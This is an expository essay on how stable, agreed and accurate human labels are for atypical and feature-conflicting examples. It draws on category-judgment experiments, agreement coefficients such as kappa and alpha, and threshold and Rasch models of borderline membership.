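# How reliable are human judgments on atypical examples whose features conflict?

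## The question, and three meanings of "reliable"

Many machine-learning systems learn human categories from labels. A person looks at an example, such as a photograph, a sentence or an answer to a question, and assigns it to a category. Researchers call this person an annotator, whether a crowd worker, a student or a medical specialist. Psychologists collect the same kind of judgment to find out how people sort things into categories such as fruit, furniture and fish. Most examples are easy because the features of everyday things tend to occur together. An animal with feathers, for instance, usually has wings and a beak as well. When an example's features conflict, people will still label it if asked, but it is less obvious how far anyone can rely on the label.

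*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. Suppose a system has to learn two categories, A and B. Every A in its training data is a red square and every B is a blue circle. A blue square is an A if the categories depend on shape, but a B if they depend on color. Both rules fit every training example, so more red squares and blue circles would not show which rule is intended. Tamkin and colleagues call this task ambiguity, meaning that the training data do not determine what the user wants for every possible input.

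A single label on a blue square could settle whether the user wants to sort by colour or by shape, so asking about one is both useful and risky. If an annotator mislabels one red square among a thousand, the other 999 labels outweigh the mistake, but there are no other labels to outweigh a mistake on the blue square. The system learns nothing from an annotator who guesses. An annotator who sorts by colour when the user wanted shape does more harm, because the system may then apply the wrong rule to every blue square. Tamkin and colleagues list label noise (wrong or inconsistent labels) among the reasons why letting smaller, older models choose which examples to ask about often disappointed in practice.

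### When features come apart

A feature is any property of an example that someone could use to sort it, such as colour, shape, the background of a photograph or the length of an answer. Two features correlate when they occur together more often than they would by chance. A shortcut feature predicts the label in familiar data but is not what the label means. In Waterbirds, a set of images made by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds, 95% of the training images show a waterbird over water or a landbird over land. A system could classify most of these images correctly from the background alone. Unedited photographs can also contain shortcuts. In a set that Tamkin and colleagues assembled for detecting people, 90% of the training pictures with people also contained a building.

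A feature-conflicting example is one in which features that usually point to the same label point to different ones, such as the blue square or a duck in a wood. A contrastive query is a question put to a person about an example, or a pair of examples, chosen because competing interpretations of the task give different answers. "Is this blue square an A?" is a contrastive query, but the same question about another red square is not, because the answer is yes under either rule.

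Typicality, in its exact sense, is an example's graded standing within a category. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked 400 students to list the attributes of 120 things, twenty from each of six categories. Four of the categories had only one attribute that all twenty members shared, and two had none. The members that other people had rated as the best examples tended to share the most attributes with the rest. Chair came first among the furniture, rug thirteenth and telephone last.

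Rosch and Mervis tie the idea to cue validity, the frequency with which a cue accompanies one category divided by its frequency across all the relevant categories. In the toy data, "square" has a cue validity of 1 for A and "blue" has a cue validity of 1 for B. The statistics that rank chairs above rugs as examples of furniture therefore support A and B equally for the blue square.

An atypical member belongs to its category but shares few of the usual features. Hampton (2007), in *Stability in Concepts and Evaluating the Truth of Generic Statements*, gives the example of the coconut, which is a poorer example of fruit than the apple, although both are plainly fruit. A borderline case neither clearly belongs to the category nor clearly falls outside it. Such a case can arise without any conflict of features. Hampton asks whether a person in France with assets of $100,000 is rich, which involves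 only one quantity. Conflicting features also don't always make a case borderline, since a whale resembles a fish in some ways but is clearly a mammal.

### Whales and rugs

A whale is shaped like a fish and lives where fish live, but biology classes it as a mammal, which settles the question for anyone who knows the rule. Answering "fish" to a biological question is therefore a mistake. People buy a rug for the living room along with the sofa, but it lies on the floor like a carpet, and no universally accepted authority has ruled on whether it is furniture.

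Much ordinary knowledge that nobody has written down as a definition falls between these two. Hampton points out that almost all car tyres are both black and round, so frequency alone would give the two features equal weight. Yet a white round object could more plausibly be a tyre than a black square one, because roundness is part of how a tyre works. People who understand the causes can resolve a conflict that correlations alone leave open, but they have no such understanding of the blue square.

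A study by Hampton gives some evidence that people themselves feel the difference. Students answered questions of membership with "clearly yes", "intermediate" or "clearly not", then explained each "intermediate" by choosing from a list of reasons. Ignorance accounted for 49% of the explanations for fruit, vegetables, fish, insects and sciences, which have something like technical definitions, but only 8% for sports, tools and furniture. For that second group, students mostly chose ambiguity (51%) or how broadly one takes the category (40%). The study relies on introspection, as Hampton concedes. About half of the doubts in the first group also had explanations other than ignorance, so the type of category is only a rough guide, and each example has to be checked to see whether a shared rule covers it.

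Disagreement means something different in each case. Some knowledge of biology should resolve most disagreement about whales. Disagreement about rugs would remain even among careful annotators, because it comes from the example or from the definition of the label. This is item ambiguity. The blue square is ambiguous too, until the asker gives an instruction such as "sort by shape", and then it has a correct answer, as the whale does. Askers who could write every such instruction in advance would have less need of annotators.

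### Stable, agreed, intended

Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis (the systematic coding of texts and images), distinguishes three meanings of "reliable" for coded data. In his *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, stability is whether one coder can repeat their own coding later. Replicability, which he elsewhere calls reproducibility, is whether different coders, working independently from the same instructions, produce the same result. Accuracy is whether the coding matches a trusted standard. For labels on single examples, the plainer terms are stability (how often the same person gives the same label when asked again), agreement (how often different people give the same label to the same example), and match with the intended label (the one that follows from the feature or rule the asker wants people to use).

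How independent are they? Take five annotators and a user who wants shape, so that the intended label for the blue square is A.

The match can fail even when stability and agreement are both 100%. If all five people sort by colour, they all answer B today and again next month, but B is the wrong label. Repeating the question or hiring more people who sort by colour would not expose the error.

Annotators can disagree with each other even when each is stable and their labels match the intended ones, but only if the match is judged by majority vote. Suppose three annotators always answer A, the intended label, and two always answer B. The majority label is then the intended one, but only four of the ten possible pairs of annotators agree. This can't happen if the match is judged person by person, because people who all give the intended label also agree with each other.

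Stability cannot fail without the match to the intended label also failing, because a person who changes their answer can give the intended label at most once. For example, all five people might answer A today and B next month, perhaps because something in between drew their attention to colour. They agree completely on both days, but their answers match the intended label on only one of them. More generally, if a person gives the intended label to at least 95% of the examples on each of two occasions, their two sets of answers must be the same for at least 90%.

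A close match therefore guarantees the other two, but not the reverse. Krippendorff likewise ranks evidence of accuracy as the strongest, followed by replicability and then stability. Evidence of accuracy is also the hardest to get. He observes that trusted standards are rare, and that where one exists there is little point in coding the material again, except to test a small sample. He chooses replicability as his measure, but warns that coders who discuss their answers or resolve doubts by consensus raise the agreement without making the data more replicable.

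Feature-conflicting examples are a partial exception to the shortage of standards, because the person who pastes a duck onto a forest background knows which bird it is. But that person has decided which feature should count, and annotators who haven't been told may reasonably choose another.

Stability is usually measured by test and retest, in which annotators receive some of the same items again after an interval. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, notes that this takes time and money and can introduce carelessness and fatigue. For comparisons, he proposes looking for cycles instead. An annotator who prefers the first sentence to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first has been inconsistent without answering any question twice. When features conflict, however, a cycle that looks like carelessness may come from a change of criterion,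 such as judging two of the pairs on grammar and the last on fluency.

### Counting agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of examples to which two annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators, one can use the share of pairs that agree. Psychologists who study categories often prefer the nonmodal response rate, the share of people whose answer differs from the most common one. If seven people in ten call a rug furniture, the rate is 30%. With two possible answers, the rate cannot exceed 50%, and in a large group with a rate of *m*, two people picked at random agree with probability 1 − 2*m*(1 − *m*). At a rate of 30%, 70% of people give the most common answer, but two people picked at random agree only 58% of the time.

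None of these figures allows for luck. Two people who toss coins between two labels will agree half the time. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that percentage agreement therefore has no meaningful zero, and that it also depends on how many labels are on offer. Chance-corrected coefficients repair this. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

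κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead and is defined as α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. On both scales, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) works through an example in which Meg and Owen each answer yes or no to the same ten items. Meg says yes twice and Owen four times. They agree on six items, one yes and five noes, so the observed disagreement is 0.4. Their 20 answers include 6 yeses and 14 noes, so the probability that two answers drawn at random differ is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095. Although Meg and Owen agree on 60% of the items, this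 is barely better than the agreement expected if their answers were shuffled.

Kappa gives nearly the same result, 0.09. It computes chance agreement from each annotator's own rate of saying yes, while alpha pools the answers. Hayes and Krippendorff criticize kappa for this because including the differences between annotators' rates in the baseline lets systematic disagreement raise the coefficient. Alpha also works with any number of annotators and with missing answers.

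Both coefficients can be surprisingly low when one label is rare, even if raw agreement is high. Suppose two annotators search 100 photographs for something unusual, and each flags five. They both flag one photograph and both leave 91 unflagged, so their raw agreement is 92%. Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95², or 0.905, so kappa is only 0.16. If both annotators had used the two labels equally often, the same 92% would have given a kappa of 0.84.

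*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) shows with real data that kappa can be low even when observed agreement is high. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. On whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, observed agreement was 84% and kappa was 0.04. On a quality score that divided the trials more evenly, observed agreement was 87% and kappa was 0.74. The low kappa is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from −1 to 1. Zec and colleagues recommend an alternative coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which is 0.88 for the randomisation question.

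Researchers dispute whether kappa is at fault here. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) reports that Gwet considers it illegitimate to estimate chance agreement as if every rating had been random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve when nearly all the cases are alike. Their reply has force for rare labels. One of the three evaluators never used "community", so all three never agreed that the label applied, and the high raw agreement came entirely from the common answer that it did not.

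Feature-conflicting examples are also usually rare, so a figure for a whole dataset can hide how people judge them. Suppose a dataset has 950 ordinary images with 99% agreement and 50 images containing a conflict with 60% agreement. Overall agreement is 97%. Artstein, in a chapter on agreement between annotators, notes that a single coefficient may mask differences between items and between people, and favours using agreement studies to explore the data instead of just passing or failing a labelling scheme. That requires counts for each item, with disagreement between people counted separately from people changing their own answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, kept both counts for hundreds of items, including borderline cases such as whether bookends are furniture.

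## Repeated judgments about borderline members of everyday categories

McCloskey and Glucksberg gave 30 Princeton undergraduates 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first belonged to the second. About a month later the same students judged all the pairs again. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category on a ten-point scale.

Verheyen, Hampton and Storms (2010), in *A probabilistic threshold model*, highlight some of the results for vehicles. Every student said that a car is a vehicle, none said that an apartment is, and nobody changed either answer between the two sessions. For parachutes, 52% of the answers were yes and 48% were no, and nine students (30%) changed their answer.

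The parachute had an average typicality of 4.38, in the part of the scale where answers were least reliable by both measures. The nonmodal response rate peaked there at 36%, and 22% of answers changed between sessions. Both figures dropped quickly towards the ends of the scale. Students repeated 88% of their answers across all items, but this average obscures the lower consistency in the middle of the scale.

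Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, found nearly the same thing with 60 students in Chicago. The students judged 24 items in each of eight categories, then judged them again three to four weeks later, when they were told not to try to recall their earlier answers. Disagreement peaked at around 35% for items of middling typicality. Students repeated about 82% of their answers on these items, compared with 90% overall. The share of answers that differed from the most common answer ranged widely by category, from 10% for fish to 24% for sciences. When Verheyen and colleagues gave a Dutch translation of the same lists to 250 students in Leuven, disagreement peaked at 37%.

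The pattern is therefore well replicated, at least among students judging printed words. However, the researchers did not choose these items for having conflicting features, though some do have them. Jogging takes exertion but little skill, while darts takes skill but little exertion, so each fits "sport" in a different way. Other items may just share a moderate number of features with the category. The figures are a baseline for examples with conflicting features, and only a few of the items test such examples directly.

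### Does it help to say what the labels are for?

People might waver because the question gives them too little context. The psychologists Nick Braisby and Bradley Franks argued that categories look vague largely because experimenters supply no context, so people make up their own. Someone planning the look of a living room may count a television as furniture, while someone planning the electrical outlets may not. If this is the main cause, stating the purpose of the classification should make people agree with each other more and change their answers less.

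Hampton and colleagues tested this by dividing their 60 students into three groups. One group got no context, and a second got technical purposes, such as advising a government body on which crops a vegetable regulation should cover. The third got practical purposes, such as sorting a department store's stock so that staff could find things where they expected them. The purposes made almost no difference. Answers that differed from the most common one made up 18.6% of the total without a context, 18.0% with a technical one and 17.1% with a practical one. Students repeated 90%, 89% and 91% of their answers, in the same order. The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point difference in either measure, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one could have gone undetected.

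The students may have skimmed the instructions, so in a second experiment 40 new students explained the scenario aloud and spent a minute describing how they would classify the items before they began. Disagreement under the practical purposes stayed at 17%, but under the technical purposes it rose from 18% to 21%. The transcripts show that the students understood the scenarios and mostly planned to rely on each item's characteristics and their "gut feeling". A few looked for defining features but did not apply them systematically. Hampton and colleagues suggest that different students may have thought of different rules, which would explain how more thought could reduce agreement.

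The department store scenario was the exception. For tools, disagreement was 17% in this scenario and 24% with no context, and the share of repeated answers rose from 87% to 90%. For furniture, students repeated 93% of their answers instead of 89%, but they agreed with each other no more than with no context. They seem to have pictured the layout of a real shop, where refrigerators and dishwashers are in the electrical department, and so used a sorting scheme they all already knew.

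Braisby and Franks had found larger effects in an unpublished study of things that look like an egg but lack its substance, such as an Easter egg, or have the substance but not the look, such as a scrambled egg. People who took a sculptor's perspective gave more weight to appearance than people who took a biologist's. Hampton and colleagues deliberately avoided scenarios that favoured one feature over another, as these perspectives do. They expect that a scenario about a foundation promoting public fitness would have moved disco dancing into "sport" and chess out of it. Together, the results suggest that a stated purpose helps when people can tell from it which feature counts, and does little when they still have to work that out.

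### A criterion on a noisy scale

Hampton explains these results with the threshold model. In this model, a person compares the item with a prototype, a mental summary of the features that members of the category usually have, and judges that it belongs to the category if their overall similarity exceeds some criterion. Both the similarity and the criterion can change. A month later, the person may think of different features or apply a stricter criterion.

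Let *s* be the item's average similarity to the prototype and *c* the average criterion. On any one occasion the person says yes if *s* + *e* > *c*, where *e* is random noise that covers both sources of variation. If *e* follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the probability of a yes is

*q* = Φ((*s* − *c*)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 when *s* equals *c*.

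If the person judges the same item twice, with independent noise each time, the probability of a yes followed by a no is *q*(1 − *q*). The reverse order is equally likely, so the answers differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). This probability is highest when *q* is 0.5, at the criterion itself, because even slight noise in either direction decides the answer there. The further an item is from the criterion, the more noise it takes to change the answer.

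| Distance of the item from the criterion | Chance of the likelier answer | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Half a standard deviation | 69% | 43% |
| One standard deviation | 84% | 27% |
| Two standard deviations | 98% | 4% |

This also explains why an atypical member need not be a borderline case. A penguin is much less similar to the bird prototype than a robin is, but both are similar enough to count as birds (Hampton, 2007, *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*).

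Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, had already fitted the curve to McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, using 482 items from 17 categories. After an adjustment for the mix of items in each category's list, the best fit was

*z* = −2.91 + 0.57 × typicality

where *z* is the distance from the criterion in standard deviations. The curve crosses 50% at a typicality of about 5.1. One point higher on the typicality scale, it gives 72% yes answers, and two points higher, 87%. Predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.93. Easy items account for part of this success, since almost any theory would predict that a bee is not a bird. For the 324 items with between 5% and 95% yes answers, the correlation was 0.85, which is still high for a prediction that uses only another group's ratings of typicality.

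A curve fitted to group averages cannot show whether individuals behave this way. Verheyen and colleagues therefore turned to the Rasch model, which educational testers developed to relate a student's ability to the difficulty of a question. Here it relates a person's threshold to an item's similarity:

Pr(person *p* says yes to item *i*) = exp[α(βᵢ − θₚ)] / (1 + exp[α(βᵢ − θₚ)])

The item's position on the similarity scale is βᵢ, the person's threshold is θₚ, and α sets how sharply the answers change around the threshold. A liberal judge has a low θₚ and accepts items that a strict judge rejects. The curve has almost the same shape as Hampton's, but each person has their own threshold.

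The model fitted all eight categories in the Leuven data. Its estimated positions for the items correlated at between 0.94 and 0.98 with other students' typicality ratings, which the model had not used. It also reproduced the amount of disagreement at each level of typicality almost exactly, predicting a peak of 36% when the observed peak was 37%. People who were strict about one category had only a mild tendency to be strict about others, with the highest correlation, 0.34, between furniture and tools.

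Verheyen and colleagues also tried a version in which everyone shares one threshold, but it failed. If everyone has the same probability of saying yes to an item, one person's two answers should differ as often as two people's answers do. In the data, answers from two people differed more often.

The Rasch model is less successful at predicting how stable answers are. For items in the middle of the scale, it gives a 26% chance that a person departs from their own likelier answer. Verheyen and colleagues compare this with the 22% and 18% of answers that changed at retest, but these are different quantities. Someone who says yes 77% of the time departs from their usual answer 23% of the time, but two of their answers differ 35% of the time. The model therefore implies that at least 26% of answers would change, which is more than changed in either experiment. Memory of earlier answers may account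 for some of the gap. The model also has to treat a person's settled opinion about a single item as noise, such as when a generally strict judge has always counted chess as a sport.

### Divided groups and wavering people

Hampton notes that if 60% of a sample say that chess is a sport, each person might be unsure and say yes with probability 0.6, or 60% might firmly believe that it is a sport while 40% firmly believe that it is not. Researchers have to ask the same people again to distinguish between these possibilities.

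Let person *i* say yes to an item with probability *q*ᵢ, and let *p* be the average of these probabilities over everyone. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the total variance of the answers is *p*(1 − *p*), and it splits into two parts:

*p*(1 − *p*) = Var(*q*) + E[*q*(1 − *q*)]

The first part, Var(*q*), is the variance due to stable differences in people's probabilities. The second, E[*q*(1 − *q*)], is the average variance within a person, which is due to wavering. The equation holds because Var(*q*) = E[*q*²] − *p*² and E[*q*(1 − *q*)] = *p* − E[*q*²], so the E[*q*²] terms cancel. One person's two answers differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), so the share of answers that change at retest is 2E[*q*(1 − *q*)]. The variance due to wavering is therefore half that share.

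In the study by Hampton and colleagues, about 35% of answers to the middling items differed from the most common answer. For an item that most people accept, *p* is therefore 0.65, and the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275. About 18% of answers changed, so wavering contributes half of 0.18, or 0.09, which is 40% of the total. Stable differences between people make up the other 60%. The same calculation on McCloskey and Glucksberg's peak figures, 36% minority answers and 22% changed answers, gives 52% stable difference.

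The 60% is also the chance-corrected agreement (kappa) between students' first and second answers. Students changed 18% of their answers. If each second answer were drawn at random from the whole group's answers, 45.5% would change, so kappa is 1 − 18/45.5, or 0.60. The raw agreement of 82% makes students look more consistent because it includes agreement expected by chance.

These splits are rough. The rates are averages over items, which makes the stable share look too large. If half the items had 20% nonmodal answers and half had 50%, the mean would still be 35%, but the average variance would be 0.205 instead of 0.2275, and the stable share would drop to 56%. Memory also inflates the stable share, because students who repeat an answer they remember from last month look more settled than they are. If memory prevented a quarter of changes, the rate of change without it would be 24% and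 the stable share would be 47%. Real changes of opinion between the sessions would make the stable share look too small, because the calculation counts them as wavering.

Looking at single items avoids the averaging problem. For the parachute, 52% of answers were yes and 30% changed, so wavering makes up 60% of the variance. In *The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012), 58% of answers from a group of 32 London students denied that chess is a sport and 83% stayed the same, so about 65% of the variance is stable differences between people. The samples are too small to prove that the two items differ, but a difference would make sense, because many people have an opinion about chess and few have ever had to decide whether a parachute is a vehicle.

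Stable differences between people can have two sources. Two people may rank activities in the same order of sportiness but draw the line at different points, as in the Rasch model, or they may rank the activities differently. In *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, Verheyen and Storms give the example of people who disagree over whether hiking or darts is the better example of a sport because they emphasise different aspects of the activity. They call this kind of difference ambiguity. It is the kind to expect when an example's features conflict, because each person may have a settled view of which feature matters. Asking the same people again averages out their wavering but does not remove this kind of disagreement.

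### Being sure does not make an answer stable

People might be more consistent if they could set doubtful items aside. Someone who knows that olives are a hard case could answer "unsure" both times and keep yes and no for the clear ones. Hampton and colleagues tested this with 32 students, who judged 150 statements twice, a week apart. Half the students chose between true and false. The other half could answer that they were 100% sure a statement was true, 100% sure it was false, or not sure either way.

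Students can be inconsistent in more ways with three possible answers than with two, so the raw rates are not comparable. The researchers instead measured how consistently students separated "100% sure it's true" from the other two answers, then did the same for "100% sure it's false". For statements about categories, such as "an olive is a fruit", consistency was 0.82 without the unsure option and 0.81 with it. For general knowledge, such as whether Adidas makes more shoes than Reebok, it rose from 0.82 without the option to 0.90 with it.

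The threshold model predicts the result for categories. A person with three possible answers needs two criteria, a high one between "sure it's true" and "unsure" and a low one between "unsure" and "sure it's false". An olive that lay on the single criterion when there were only two answers may now fall safely between the two criteria. But another item, perhaps a coconut, now lies close to the high criterion, and the person may be sure about it this week and unsure the next. The similarity and the criteria are as noisy as before, so the extra option only changes which items get inconsistent answers.

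Judgments about general knowledge differ because people can lack the relevant information. Someone who knows nothing about the output of shoe companies will find nothing relevant in memory either week, so "unsure" is a stable answer. If forced to choose, they have to guess, and may guess differently each time. When people judge whether an olive belongs to a category, they always have some relevant knowledge to weigh. Students repeated about 80% of their "unsure" answers to general knowledge statements but only about half of those to category statements.

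Part of the improvement for general knowledge could be an artefact. If students rarely choose "100% sure it's true", most pairs of answers will fall outside that option both times and count as consistent. In a further experiment with new statements, Hampton and colleagues adjusted for how common each answer was, and the advantage for general knowledge remained. For categories, a larger test with 62 students and 132 items again found little difference, with consistency at 83.2% for two answer options and 83.6% for three.

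In the first of these experiments, 13 of the 32 students admitted trying to recall their answers from the week before, and the researchers found no significant effect on consistency. But with groups this small, a moderate effect could easily go undetected, so memory may still have made the judgments look more stable than they were.

In 4% to 7% of the category judgments, depending on the experiment, students were sure of one answer at first and sure of the opposite at retest, compared with 1% to 3% for general knowledge. People know that categories have grey areas and can give reasons for calling an item intermediate, as Hampton's earlier students did, but they are much less consistent about which items belong there. Some labelling projects also provide an "unsure" button, but given this inconsistency, they cannot rely on it to collect the same borderline cases each time.

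Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have exact boundaries and that people just don't know where they are. On this view, there is a fact about whether an olive is a fruit in the everyday sense. Hampton objects that nobody can explain how a word like "tall" became attached to one exact height, or whether Scots and New Zealanders use the same one. In the "unsure" experiments, people's ignorance of ordinary facts was stable but their doubt about categories was not, which is a smaller difficulty for the view. That doesn't refute the view, which is about what makes a statement true, not what people find in memory. But it does mean that an asker can't treat an annotator's doubt about a borderline item as a gap in knowledge that the annotator can reliably report.

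### A criterion that moves with the examples

Besides varying at random, a person's criterion can drift in one direction, depending on what else they have been looking at. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, blue dots became rarer after the first 200. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Other students saw a constant mix, and their judgments did not shift.

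The shift occurred even when the researchers told students that blue dots would definitely become less common, instructed them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. It also occurred when the decrease was abrupt, and it reversed when blue dots became more common. Levari and colleagues found the same pattern when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether to accept or reject research proposals on ethical grounds. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

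In the threshold model, *c* has moved for everyone who saw the changing mix. A move of half a standard deviation can raise an item's share of yes answers from 50% to 69%. Annotators who work through the same sequence may all shift together, so they could keep agreeing with each other while their labels change. A retest would reveal the drift because most of the changes would go in the same direction, whereas random wavering produces about as many changes from yes to no as from no to yes.

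Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that research on visual search has usually found the opposite effect, with people missing more targets and becoming less willing to call an ambiguous item a target when targets are rare. Albrecht and Spektor review two further challenges in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*. In later research by Levari, the shift shrank or disappeared when the rare category also came to include more extreme examples. This fits the theory that people judge an item by its position within the range they have recently seen. Other researchers found the shift in judgments of women's body size but not of men's, which is hard to explain if the shift is an automatic response to any change in frequency.

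Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare. Its judgments shifted towards the common category, the opposite of the shift in Levari's students, and it identified only 61% of the rare items. They infer that learning from a sequence of examples is not enough to produce the human effect.

The direction of the shift therefore depends on the task, but the mix of examples can clearly affect judgments. This matters for anyone who collects conflict examples in bulk, because a batch of mostly hard cases has few clear ones to anchor the criterion. How far such a batch would move the labels is uncertain, because Levari's dots varied only along a scale from purple to blue and had no conflicting features.

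### Whales, olives and the word "technically"

A single similarity scale works well for most items, but when Hampton compared the fitted curve with McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, 36 of the 482 items lay well away from it. People called whales, porpoises and seals fish less often than their typicality predicted, and called tomatoes and olives fruit more often. For possible fish with typicality ratings between 5 and 6, the share of yes answers ranged from 20% to 90%.

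Tomatoes, like whales, have conflicting features, since they are botanically fruits but lack the usual taste and use. The positions of tomatoes and whales suggest that people give appearance more weight when they rate typicality than when they decide on membership. Other exceptions had simpler causes. Lampreys, for example, probably got low typicality ratings because few students knew what they were.

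To test these explanations, Hampton asked 20 students to sort the items into four groups: clear members, things that are members "only technically speaking", things that are "technically speaking" not members, and clear nonmembers. Each of the two technical answers made up about a tenth of all answers. These answers helped to explain the exceptions for fish, insects, birds and other animals. Among equally typical items, more people accepted an item if many students called it a technical member, and fewer accepted it if many called it technically a nonmember.

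For clothing, furniture, vehicles and other artefacts, students often used the technical answers, but these explained nothing extra. The judgments depended instead on whether the item belonged better in another category. For example, some students may have rejected a refrigerator as furniture because it is an appliance.

Students also contradicted each other about what is technically a fish. When more students called an item only technically a fish, more of the others tended to call it technically not a fish, with a correlation of 0.59 across items. Students gave both answers for sharks, stingrays and seahorses, all of which biologists class as fish. Hampton suggests that some students used "technically" just to mark a hard case, or felt that a technical rule existed without knowing enough to apply it. The instructions made a similar mistake by offering the kangaroo as something that might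 technically not be a mammal. Hampton later learned that marsupials are mammals.

People may also judge by appearance when they know the rule. In the same article, Hampton describes an earlier experiment of his in which students read about the offspring of two zebras that had been raised on a special diet and now looked and behaved exactly like a horse. Only a third agreed that it was really a zebra. Another question described a fruit that had grown on an orange tree but looked and tasted like a lemon, and again only a third accepted it as an orange. Most people presumably know that zebras give birth to zebras, so the students who rejected the zebra seem to have made an error despite knowing the rule. Hampton is more cautious. He suggests that they may have believed a diet could change what kind of animal it was, or may have taken "zebra" as a name for animals that look and act like zebras,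 in which case they were not judging by parentage.

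## Experiments where a stated rule conflicts with familiar appearance or belief

Hampton could not be sure whether the students who rejected the horse-like zebra had made a mistake or had a different rule in mind. Other psychologists have avoided this problem by inventing categories and telling people the rule. Every example then has an intended label, so it is clear when someone makes a mistake.

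### Builders and diggers

In *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule*, Allen and Brooks (1991) asked people to sort cartoon animals into "builders" and "diggers", based on how the animals made their homes. They told people the rule at the start. In one version, a builder had at least two of three features: an angular body, spots and long legs. Any other animal was a digger. The rule had no exceptions, and the animal's neck, number of legs and background scenery did not affect its category.

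People practised on eight animals, which they saw five times each in random order. After each answer, two slides showed how the animal made its home. In the test, they saw the practice animals four more times each and eight new animals once each, without feedback. Each new animal had a twin among the practice animals that differed only in whether it had spots. This difference did not affect the category of four new animals, but it changed the category of the other four, so that applying the rule gave one answer and judging by the twin gave the other.

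Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, list the animals from a later version of the task, where the builder features are six legs, an angular body and spots. One practice animal has six legs, a round body, no spots, a short neck and a long tail. It is a digger because it has only one builder feature. Its twin in the test differs only in having spots, which give it a second builder feature and make it a builder. Someone who judges by resemblance will call the twin a digger, because four of its five features match a digger they have already seen five times.

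Noelle's *On the Normativity of Failing to Recall Valid Advice* reports that people classified about 80% of the new animals correctly when the twin belonged to the same category, but only about 55% when it belonged to the other category. They also took longer to reach a correct answer when the categories differed.

People were probably not guessing, even though their 55% accuracy is close to chance. Suppose they copy the twin's label on a share *r* of trials and otherwise try to apply the rule, succeeding with probability *a*. Their accuracy is then *r* + (1 − *r*)*a* when the twin is in the same category and (1 − *r*)*a* when it is not. The difference between the two is *r*, or 25%. On this simple account, people went by resemblance on about a quarter of trials and applied the rule correctly on about 73% of the rest.

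Someone who always copied the label of the most similar practice animal would have been right on all 32 repeats and four of the eight new animals, or 90% of the test trials. Only the other four new animals, where resemblance conflicted with the rule, could reveal this shortcut, just as only images with conflicting backgrounds reveal reliance on the background in Waterbirds.

### Which resemblances mislead people

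Allen's doctoral thesis, *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules*, describes when the effect occurs. It disappeared when people read lists of features instead of looking at pictures. It persisted when people concentrated on accuracy, even though they took much longer to answer. People also had more trouble with the misleading animals when most of the other animals in the test were familiar, so they may be especially likely to misjudge a few conflict examples scattered among ordinary ones.

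People usually noticed their mistakes at once, which suggests that they were still using the rule to check their answers. A labelling tool that let annotators undo their last answer might therefore help them correct many of these errors. Asking annotators what went wrong would be less useful, because when Allen questioned the people who had concentrated on accuracy, fewer than half considered that resemblance to an earlier animal might have caused their errors.

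Regehr and Brooks (1993) found the effect when the features of each animal formed a distinctive whole, but not when the animals lacked this individuality. It also disappeared when the new animals differed from their twins in neck and tail as well as spots. Regehr's thesis, *Perceptual manifestations of an analytic structure*, distinguishes the look of a whole animal from that of its separate parts, such as its particular spots. Familiar parts were not enough to mislead people if the whole animal looked different.

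Thibaut and Gelaes noticed that the two kinds of new animal also differed in how hard it was to apply the rule. An animal with all three builder features, or none, is easy to classify because any two of its features determine its category. Adding or removing spots doesn't change that category, so all the easy animals were in the group with helpful twins. The order of the features in the rule could also matter, because changing the spots changes the category only if the other two features disagree. If the rule mentioned spots last, people who followed its order had to check all three features of an animal with a misleading twin, but could stop after two for an animal with a helpful twin.

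When Thibaut and Gelaes repeated the experiment with 24 students and corrected for both problems, the effect was no longer reliable. Students made errors on 10% of the animals with misleading twins and 6% of those with helpful ones. The experiment had an 86% chance of detecting a 20-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. It also left the practice animals out of the main test, although Allen had found that seeing familiar animals made the misleading ones harder.

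In a second experiment, the new animals differed from their twins in body shape instead of spots. Rounding off an angular body changes an animal's appearance less than removing its spots does. Ten students who saw the alternatives for 0.3 seconds chose the reshaped animal as the more similar one 76% of the time. Another 20 students were tested with these closer twins and had the rule on a sheet of paper in front of them throughout. They made errors on 45% of the animals with misleading twins and 3% of those with helpful ones. Correct answers typically took them 2.3 seconds with misleading twins and 1.6 seconds with helpful ones.

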